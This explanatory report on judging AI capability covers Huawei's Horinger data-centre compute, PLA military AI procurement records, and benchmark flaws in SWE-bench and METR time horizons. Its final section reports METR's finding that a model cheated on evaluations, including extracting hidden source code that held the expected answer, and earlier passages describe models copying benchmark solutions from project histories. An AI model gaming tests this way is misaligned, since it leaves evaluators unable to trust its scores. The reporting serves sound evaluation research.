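### Huawei's site at Horinger

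Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has one of the country's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Its timeline of the site relies on small visual clues. For example, a spinning fan leaves coloured traces in a satellite image because the camera records different colours at slightly different moments.

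| Date | Main evidence for the newest building | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, fans spinning | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans spinning, cars parked outside | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 complete, fans spinning | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Official completion filing for Building 2, plus three months to install servers | 104,000 | 216 MW |
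| February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 under construction; build times of similar buildings | 141,000 | 351 MW |

In March 2026 Building 4 already had cooling towers, but Epoch did not count it. A crane still stood over the building, and no water vapour was visible above the towers.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of Epoch's findings, breaks the current total down into about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch had estimated from the cooling equipment that four buildings, three of them already running, could support 286 MW of IT power. As cross-checks, the article gives the capacity of the substation, 304 MW, and of the backup generators, 230 MW. The three figures are roughly consistent on how much power the site could use, but they don't show how many chips Huawei has installed.

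Epoch assumes that about 76% of the racks, the frames that hold the servers, are in use, based on a reported occupancy rate for the whole Horinger New Area. Officials count 62 data-centre projects there at various stages, and Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier than the area as a whole. If every rack in Huawei's three running buildings were in use, the buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of the estimated 81,000.

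According to ABC Color, the authorities report 146,000 petaflops of AI computing power for the entire zone (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). Epoch estimates 160,000 petaflops for Huawei's campus alone. Both figures could be correct if the officials counted 16-bit operations and Epoch counted 8-bit ones, which AI chips typically perform about twice as fast. Anyone comparing two totals needs to know which kind of operation was counted in each.

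*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. The estimate is precise enough to support some conclusions, since an error of 40% in either direction would leave it at 5% to 10%. Observers can learn less from the site about any particular AI system. Its servers suit the training and running of large models, but Cottier and Bye think it probably serves a wide range of users and applications.

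### From computing power to attainable scores

To say anything about capability, an observer first has to turn a site's speed into a training budget. If a site can perform F operations per second at its peak, and a developer uses it at an average fraction u of that rate for t seconds, the training run consists of

C = F × u × t

operations. Suppose a developer had all of Horinger for 100 days and ran it at a third of its peak speed. The budget would be about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

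Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied what test score a developer can expect from a given compute budget. They used results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others, covering releases from 2022 to 2026, on six benchmarks. They counted only the compute for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text, although the scores came from models that had also been through post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

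For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given pre-training budget do not exceed. They did not use the highest score because a single odd model can set it. One small model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on difficult mathematics, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%. The curve they fitted is

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the pre-training budget, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, and L is the most that extra compute can add. The values of a and β set where the curve rises and how steeply. It is shaped like an S, so extra compute eventually brings little further gain. For a budget of 10²⁴ operations, the attainable score is 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

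Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the curves held for later models. They divided models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and compared it with the next period's models. If nothing had changed, 98% of the later models would still fall on or below the curve. On four benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and general reasoning, the share was within two percentage points of 98%. On MATH, and to a lesser extent on a test of following instructions, more of the later models beat the curve than expected. The old curves also worked as upper limits for models released up to March 2026 that were not on the leaderboard, with exceptions mainly in mathematics.

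This is good evidence that compute limits scores on some tasks for a year or so, but it is easy to overinterpret. The curve is meant to have 98% of models at or below it, so an error of two points can mean that 4% of models beat it instead of 2%. Compute also improves the prediction less than one might expect. A flat line that ignored compute missed the target share by 3.6 points on average for later models, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues also reduced the six benchmarks to three underlying factors, which explained about 95% of the variation, and found that only one of them clearly rose with compute.

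The study also compared periods only within ranges of compute that the earlier models covered. The largest base models in common use on the leaderboard had around 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. At a third of its peak speed, Horinger could perform 10²⁴ operations in about five hours, and the 100-day run above would use 460 times as many. The leaderboard curves therefore give little guidance about a run of that size. In a separate check on leading commercial models, scores on a version of GPQA rose clearly with compute, but scores on two mathematics benchmarks did not.

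### Models that outperformed their compute

An observer who knows exactly how much compute was used to train two models, and nothing else, can still rank their capability in the wrong order. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about five months after GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was the stronger model, but Epoch AI says it probably used less training compute. The likely explanation is that OpenAI put more work into post-training on a smaller base model.

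Chinese models provide a second counterexample. In July 2026 AISI reported that two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading models by only four to seven months on cyber tasks. The hardware gap looks much longer. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site doubles every seven months. At that pace, a site with 7% of the record capacity, like Horinger, is about 27 months behind. This estimate fits the figure in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) of around 100,000 H100-equivalents at the largest sites in mid-2024.

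The two lags measure different things, since one compares single sites and the other compares models on one kind of task. The Chinese developers may also have used several sites or rented chips abroad. However, rented Nvidia chips may not explain every strong Chinese model. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that Z.ai purportedly trained its GLM-5.2 model entirely on Huawei chips, and that the model topped the open-weight leaderboards within a week of its release in June.

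Compute can mislead partly because better training methods and data let developers reach the same score with less of it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score on the hardest MATH problems for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%. Some of these gains may come from more training compute, because the comparison fixes only the size of the model, and developers may have trained the later small models on far more text. The difference between the two tests still suggests that compute is a better guide to how much a model knows than to how well it solves mathematical problems.

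Another reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can acquire abilities that another company used a great deal of compute to produce, and a count of its own developer's chips would not include that compute. Distillation helps explain how a developer with modest resources can follow closely behind the leaders. It is less likely to put that developer in front, since it requires a stronger model.

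Developers and users can also use more compute while a model works on a task, by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. Success then depends partly on how much compute the user provides, as it did on Zero Energy. Training compute does not reveal that amount, though a count of the chips available to run the model may help estimate it.

Chip counts can also overstate capability, because a developer with many chips may use them poorly and produce a weak model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. H100-equivalents measure theoretical peak performance, so they do not account for time lost to such problems.

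### What these counts can bound

Chip counts are most useful for judging how many times a developer can run a system it already has. The computation a language model performs is commonly approximated as two operations per parameter for each token. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations to process 73.1 million tokens, as many as the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. At a tenth of its peak speed, Horinger could support about 95,000 such runs a day. If the system succeeded in 1 of every 1,000 runs, a rate so low that a test of ordinary size would probably record no successes, it would succeed about 95 times a day. The true number of runs could differ considerably, because a model's speed is often limited by how fast chips move data in and out of memory, which H100-equivalents do not measure.

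The number of chips available also limits how large a training run can be in a given time. Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that, if trends held, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If that run took three months, Horinger would need nearly eight years to do the same amount of computing, so an observer can be fairly confident that nobody will carry out a run of that size there alone. The limit for Huawei or any other developer is less certain, because it might combine several sites, rent chips abroad or own data centres that analysts have not found. Production figures reduce this uncertainty because they count chips wherever they end up. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

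Construction gives some warning of when these limits will change. Among the sites Epoch had tracked by late 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. A company with no large site under construction is therefore unlikely to have a gigawatt of its own within a year, although it could rent capacity sooner. Forecasts for particular sites are less reliable. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, and Epoch estimated the date for Horinger's Building 6 by averaging the construction times of earlier buildings. Even with a correct date, an observer would know only when the chips could start running. The short lag of the Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks suggests that a developer may match a rival's capability long before it matches the rival's data centres.

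## Procurement records and equipment counts in military AI

Armed forces seldom publish test results for their AI systems, so outsiders count requests for bids, contracts and weapons on display. Defence analysts relied on such counts long before anyone counted AI chips, and some have warned for sixty years that the totals poorly predict who would win a conflict.

### Why counting forces is not enough

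In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), the RAND analyst Andrew Marshall called lists of troops and weapons "an evasion of the problem". He argued that a force has power only relative to a particular opponent in a particular situation, and that the outcome depends heavily on geography, bases and supply. In 1940 Germany quickly beat French and British forces that were roughly equal to its own. Marshall also wasn't sure that military power is transitive. A might lose to C even if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C.

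Marshall still wanted analysts to use counts, but as inputs to an estimate that also needs a description of the opponent and a way of working out how a fight would end. He found one attempt interesting because it mapped how far into Asia the United States and China could each keep a given number of units supplied. This method still counts forces, but only those a country could use in a given place. The last step, predicting the outcome, was the weakest. Analysts' calculations tended to assume that both sides would handle their forces equally well, and Marshall thought the history of war showed otherwise.

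*Military Readiness* (Betts, 1995) distinguishes between structural and operational readiness. Structural readiness is the number of organised units a country has, including those that need time to prepare. Operational readiness is the ability to fight immediately. The two compete for money, so a country can increase one at the expense of the other. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Military Readiness* illustrates the difference with Task Force Smith, an American unit in the Korean War that was ready to deploy from Japan but not to fight when it arrived.

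Outsiders can see much more of a force's structure than of its operational readiness. Hull, who worked on readiness reporting for the US Marine Corps, uses invented unit data throughout *Ready or Not* (2026) because the real figures are classified.

Bowers and Hiim (2026), writing for the US Army War College, argue that "bean counting", or comparing militaries by their spending and equipment, has become even less useful. They point out that the United States hardly seems to be competing with China if judged by budgets and ships, yet few observers accept that conclusion. Two militaries may solve the same problem with different equipment, and secrecy makes cyber capabilities almost impossible to measure. Unmanned systems are hard to assess because designs change quickly and a country's factories may produce far more in war than in peace.

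Bowers and Hiim prefer to study operational concepts, the plans that describe how a military intends to fight. They concede that these plans do not reveal who would win, and that counts of missile stocks and the like still matter. Their method, much like procurement records, is better for learning what a military is trying to do than whether it can do it.

### What the Chinese military asked for

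Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 requests for proposals that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. The three work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They picked out AI-related documents with keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset. Their definition of "AI-related" included virtual reality, data collection and smart manufacturing, so the total is not a count of AI weapons. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

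The PLA requested AI for almost every kind of military task. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to identify submarines from sonar data, track satellites or produce deepfakes. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. Many of the projects would help counter American strengths at sea and in space.

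Most of the budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to finish. Probasco and colleagues infer that many of the projects were trial purchases and that the PLA may have expected little from each. Projects on that schedule should have produced something or failed by now, but the requests do not show which.

The researchers acknowledge that they had no classified documents, no evidence of whether the proposals led to workable systems that the PLA adopted, and no information about how well any system performed. Some documents were also ambiguous. In the space requests, "algorithm" could mean AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, and the researchers included the doubtful cases. They do not cite individual requests, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other analysts cannot check their readings without their help.

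A request can also be evidence of weakness. A navy satisfied with its submarine detection would have less reason to request better software. The requests show where the PLA was trying to improve, and perhaps where it thought it was behind.

### What it bought

A separate CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined contract awards, which are one step closer to a working system. It collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years and identified 1,560 winning organisations. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. State-owned companies won the largest contracts, averaging $747,340, but most organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership.

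The number of notices published between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20%, although the study gives it as 16%. The PLA may have been buying more or publishing a larger share of what it bought.

The two studies do not show that the PLA fulfilled about a third of its requests (2,857 awards for 9,000 requests), because CSET did not match awards to requests. One project could appear in the requests twice, as a notice of intent and later as an open tender. The award data also lack a set of contracts from early 2023, and the PLA may not have published every award.

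Even a complete award notice may reveal little about the product. For example, Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". An analyst learns the supplier and the price from the notice, but not what the algorithm does.

### From contract to use in war

After the award, the supplier has to deliver the product and engineers have to connect it to the right sensors, weapons and data. Operators then have to learn to use it, and it has to keep working while an enemy tries to jam, deceive or destroy it. The probability that a request leads to a usable system is a product:

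P(usable) = P(award) × P(delivery) × P(integration) × P(trained operators) × P(works under attack)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If all five were 70%, about 17% of requests would lead to usable systems. The 70% is illustrative, since outsiders do not know any of the five values.

The PLA could still gain a capability even if each project to build it is unlikely to succeed. If ten suppliers worked on the same tool and each had an independent 17% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 84%. But the projects might share a cause of failure, such as a lack of realistic combat data, which would lower that chance. The CSET researchers still expect rapid experimentation to speed up learning even if individual systems fail, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to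 weaponize AI*.

Photographs and public displays can confirm that hardware exists, which helps show whether it was delivered, but software on a military network can't be photographed. A repeat order would suggest that the buyer was satisfied, but McFaul and colleagues note that a supplier who completes a public contract may gain access to non-public ones. Public records of a product may therefore stop because the product worked and later orders were not made public.

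The best open evidence of integration is a request that specifies what a system must connect to. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe PLA requests for systems built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One unit wanted a system for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison, and another request was for a system to control a group of unmanned vehicles. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is deploying these models, but their examples are requests, and they acknowledge that the documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption.

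Contracts for simulators are weak evidence about operator training. A subsidiary of a state aerospace company won one for a system that simulates the ground control of a drone, but the contract's title doesn't show whether the PLA would use it to train operators or to test the drone. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles in which Chinese officers, engineers and academics discuss the obstacles their own military faces in developing and deploying AI. These writers know the institutions well, but they published between 2020 and 2022, before the PLA could have tried today's language models.

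Almost no public evidence exists about how Chinese military AI performs under attack. The PLA has little recent combat experience, so analysts have to draw on minor incidents. In the BBC's *What new weapons on show at huge parade say about China's military*, an analyst doubts that Chinese forces are as good as they claim to be, and mentions a Chinese warship that rammed a smaller Chinese vessel in 2025. A single collision is weak evidence about seamanship, and even weaker evidence about AI. The United States has a similar problem. In a foreword to Hull's book, Betts writes that American forces depend on command and communication systems "never yet tested in major war".

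### The September 2025 parade

On 3 September 2025 China displayed about 100 types of military equipment in Beijing, including combat drones, underwater drones and laser weapons. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, quotes a Chinese official as saying that all of it would be "active-duty main battle equipment". If he was right, these weapons were already in service, but his statement does not cover how many the PLA has, how well its crews can use them or how much of their behaviour is autonomous.

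Trucks carried two large underwater drones, the AJX002 and the HSU100, past spectators at China's military parade, but published accounts differ on what each drone is for. In The Standard's *Show of might as China displays weapons in military parade*, an analyst calls the AJX002 "presumably a reconnaissance design" and reports that the HSU100 is said to lay mines. Asia Society's *China's Victory Parade Flexes Military and Diplomatic Clout* describes the AJX002 as the minelayer. The analysts could agree that both drones existed, but seeing a drone on a truck gives no evidence of how it navigates, communicates or chooses a target.

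The claims for the lasers are just as hard to check. An officer told CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, that the weapon strikes instantly and has virtually unlimited ammunition. To judge how useful that is, observers would need to see it fired at moving drones, in bad weather and many times in a row. ORCA's *The Dragon's Coming of Age* also raises the possibility that corruption in the PLA has led to faults in some of the equipment, and a parade would not necessarily reveal them.

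The organisers of China's weapons parade chose what to show and had reasons to impress. The Citizen's *China's parade of new weaponry sends message of deterrence* (2025) reports that military analysts and diplomats saw the parade as a signal to the United States, China's neighbours and possible arms buyers. The parade is good evidence that certain vehicles and airframes exist, but very little evidence of their operational readiness.

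### Errors in both directions

Procurement requests overstate what a military has, because some never lead to a contract and some contracts never lead to a usable product. Public records also leave out secret work, which makes them understate what a military has. McFaul and colleagues say their data almost certainly underestimate the full scope of AI-related purchases.

These errors affect different systems, so they do not cancel out. The requests that produce nothing may be mostly cheap experiments, while secrecy may hide the programmes that matter most in a war. An analyst could therefore overestimate the number of Chinese military AI systems and underestimate the best of them. Under CSET's broad definition, the $535.5 million in published awards is a lower bound on spending, but not on what the purchased systems can do. The absence of a request does not put an upper bound on capability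 either, since the PLA may have made the request in secret or may already have what it needs.

### What makes AI harder to count

A software update can change how well a drone recognises targets without changing the drone's appearance. Two drones of the same model may therefore differ greatly in capability, but an equipment count won't show the difference. A military may also acquire AI without a new purchase, because a unit with suitable computers can download an open-weight AI model such as DeepSeek's.

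The amount of hardware can also be small. McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025 to support research using DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Sixteen chips would not affect an estimate of China's total computing power, but they are enough to run models of the size the laboratory named.

Performance also depends on how closely the conditions of use resemble the training data. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) give the example of a drone whose vision system was trained only on summer images and is poorly prepared for winter. They criticise technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale the US military uses to rate a technology's maturity. A system can reach level 7 when a prototype works in an operational environment, yet still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

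Browne and Bailey propose assessing military AI on five criteria. The table's first two columns summarise their proposal, and the last gives the nearest evidence an outsider might find.

| Criterion | What an assessor would need to observe | Nearest open evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with commanders' aims and rules | Results of tests in which experts try to provoke forbidden actions | Published policies on military AI |
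| Justified confidence in performance | Error rates across many conditions, including deception and work with human operators | Demonstrations chosen by the owner |
| Governance | Audits, records of model versions, monitoring in use, a means of shutting the system down | Published regulations |
| Data readiness | How well the training and test data cover the mission, and whether new data keep arriving | Contracts for collecting or labelling data |
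| Human readiness | Training records, operators' results in exercises, procedures for supervising the system | Simulator contracts, footage of exercises |

The framework is a proposal without fixed pass marks, and Browne and Bailey accept that deciding what is "aligned" enough is partly a value judgement. They argue that a military could do the assessment with existing tools. This is plausible for its own systems, because it can see their test results and training records, but much less plausible for an adversary's. As with other tests of AI systems, a favourable result would go out of date once the developer retrained the model.

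## Benchmark scores and simulated exercises

A benchmark measures what an AI system produces, rather than the resources, such as chips and contracts, that a developer or an army has to work with. It consists of a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, usually one that a computer can apply. The score can be systematically too high or too low, and repeating the test doesn't correct this kind of error.

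### How behaviour becomes a score

The programming benchmark SWE-bench uses problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects and programmers later fixed. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, a model receives the description of a problem and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes its own change. It does not see the tests used to check that change. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the change has not broken anything else. The model solves the problem only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves. Developers commonly reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI chose in 2024 after experts checked 1,699 for faults.

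Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper on the economics of AI testing, split a score into three parts:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ (xi) is a systematic bias, and ε (epsilon) is random error, which matters less when the benchmark's validity, B, is high. Extra runs average out the random error but leave the bias unchanged. B tends to fall as models improve, because a task that every leading model solves no longer distinguishes them. It also falls when the answers become available to developers or models.

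Nobody observes q directly, so the equation can't be used to correct a score. But it helps separate two complaints that people often confuse. A benchmark may be so easy that it can't distinguish between the best models, or it may measure something other than what its users care about. The second problem is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that this failure can make a score overstate or understate what a system would do in real use.

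### Leaked answers and familiar tasks

SWE-bench problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI tested whether problems in SWE-bench Verified had leaked into training data by having GPT-5 question three other models about each one, adjusting its approach over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change and, word for word, the programmer's comment beside it. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced material from a problem when given only its identification number.

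This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from them. A better clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes for a later version of the software.

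A model can also gain points without having seen any of the test items. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train on, and that some benchmark platforms are also training platforms. Training can then improve a model on tasks of that form without improving it equally elsewhere. They mention multiple-choice medical questions, where a model scores higher if it always guesses, although guessing is harmful when a doctor relies on the answer.

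Benchmarks also cover some kinds of work much more than others. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to US occupations. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with about nine in ten. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Only 1.4% of the examples concerned management and 0.3% concerned law, although most of the work in both fields is digital. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers favour work that is easy to specify and check. An average over many such benchmarks therefore contains almost no evidence about legal or managerial work, though it may look like a measure of general ability.

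### Correct solutions that fail

OpenAI also looked for faults that make scores too low. It audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

The most common fault was that tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In a problem from the pylint project, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Other tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One programmer had fixed three faults in the mathematics library SymPy with a single change, and the benchmark's description covered only one of them, while its tests covered all three.

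A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the models may have had little room left to improve except by guessing or remembering what the tests required. Faulty tests lowered their scores and leaked answers raised them, both by unknown amounts. Two models with the same score could therefore differ in ability if one had memorised more.

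The audit was also better at finding tests that were too strict than tests that let bad solutions through, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed. Overly strict tests would show up among those problems, while overly lenient ones would mostly be among the problems that o3 solved.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It later audited this benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, then identified 200 as broken. A separate review by engineers identified 249.

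These errors could make scores either too low or too high. Some tests rejected correct work, as before, and some descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named this last fault more often than any other for 9.4% of the tasks in the whole benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

Judging by the scores, broken tasks did not always stop models. The best result on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests account for about 69 of the 249, which leaves at least 36 that it passed in some other way. It may have guessed the missing requirements or known the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly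 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

Incidental obstacles can also lower scores. Kapoor and colleagues give the examples of an agent that could do a task but runs into a test meant to keep out bots, or a limit on how many requests it can send. Having hundreds of tasks also limits the budget for each one, so a large benchmark measures average performance on a modest budget. Measuring the most a system can do requires a different kind of test.

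### Code that passes but that maintainers would reject

Even a sound test may check less than a user needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by AI models. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. METR (2026) did not tell these four whether a change came from a person or a model.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. They accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had accepted all of them at the time. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the acceptance rates were 35 percentage points below the benchmark scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject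 roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the problem. The models could probably have repaired many of these faults with comments and a second chance, which human programmers usually get. METR therefore presents the result as a warning against reading benchmark scores too literally, and does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do.

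The study has other weaknesses. The maintainers reviewed old problems without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR found that acceptance rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best at their release.

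METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. This finding and OpenAI's audit could easily both be right despite their apparent conflict, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing and checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether they had rejected one of the solutions it examined. One case in 27 is also compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

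### Time horizons

A percentage on a benchmark is hard to relate to real work. METR instead expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It runs each AI model six times on each task, then fits a curve to the model's results and finds the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

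The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an AI system can work by itself. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. The human times come from people who were new to the project, and an employee who knew the code might need much less time. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

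A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries would therefore help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes. It can be written as

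P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the task's length for a human, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. A different set of tasks can change the result. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, its estimates for the 14 models it measured again all changed somewhat, though most stayed within the earlier margins of error.

### From half the time to almost always

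METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more for 50% success, but only about 3 hours for 80% success on the same tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues that the 80% horizon is more useful for deciding how much work to give an agent without checking it. For many operational uses, even 80% is too low, since one task in five would still fail.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, but a rough calculation shows what its curve would imply. Suppose the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so

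(3.1/16)^k = 1/4, which gives k ≈ 0.84

At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, so

(t/16)^k = 1/99, which gives t ≈ 0.07 hours, or about 4 minutes

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a 50% horizon of 24 hours, because 16 hours is only a lower bound.

| Success rate | Horizon if the 50% value is 16 hours | Horizon if the 50% value is 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 24 hours |
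| 80% | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 1.2 hours | 56 minutes |
| 95% | 29 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

No one has tested this extrapolation, and there are good reasons to distrust it. If the 50% horizon is longer and the other known point stays the same, the calculated 99% horizon is shorter, because the curve is flatter and success rises more slowly towards 100% as tasks get shorter. METR also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the 50% horizon is itself uncertain.

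The shape of the curve is also doubtful. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Almost all the 95% and 99% figures in the table fall within this range. If a model's success rate hardly changes there, its 99% horizon could be close to half an hour or below two minutes, depending on whether that rate is slightly above or below 99%.

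Fithian's result also implies that a tenfold rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Measuring the 99% horizon directly would require far more tasks. An evaluator needs 299 successes in a row at each task length to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time, by the zero-failure formula given earlier. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, so it would appear to have no 99% horizon. SWE-bench Verified had faults in at least 16% of its problems, even though experts had checked them in advance.

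Whether AI can do long tasks depends on the success rate required. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, released three months earlier, was about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. These statements are compatible because METR's figure is for tasks the model is expected to complete half the time, rather than reliably.

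### How the scoring of cheating changes the result

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, produced three very different horizons from the same set of runs. The model often cheated, by which METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard harness.

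| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success gives a user little evidence of whether the model can do real work, which seldom has a hidden answer to find. The usual rule counts cheating as failure, which mixes the model's propensity to cheat with its capability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The resulting score may therefore understate capability, but it may also overstate it, because any cheating that METR failed to notice still counts as success.

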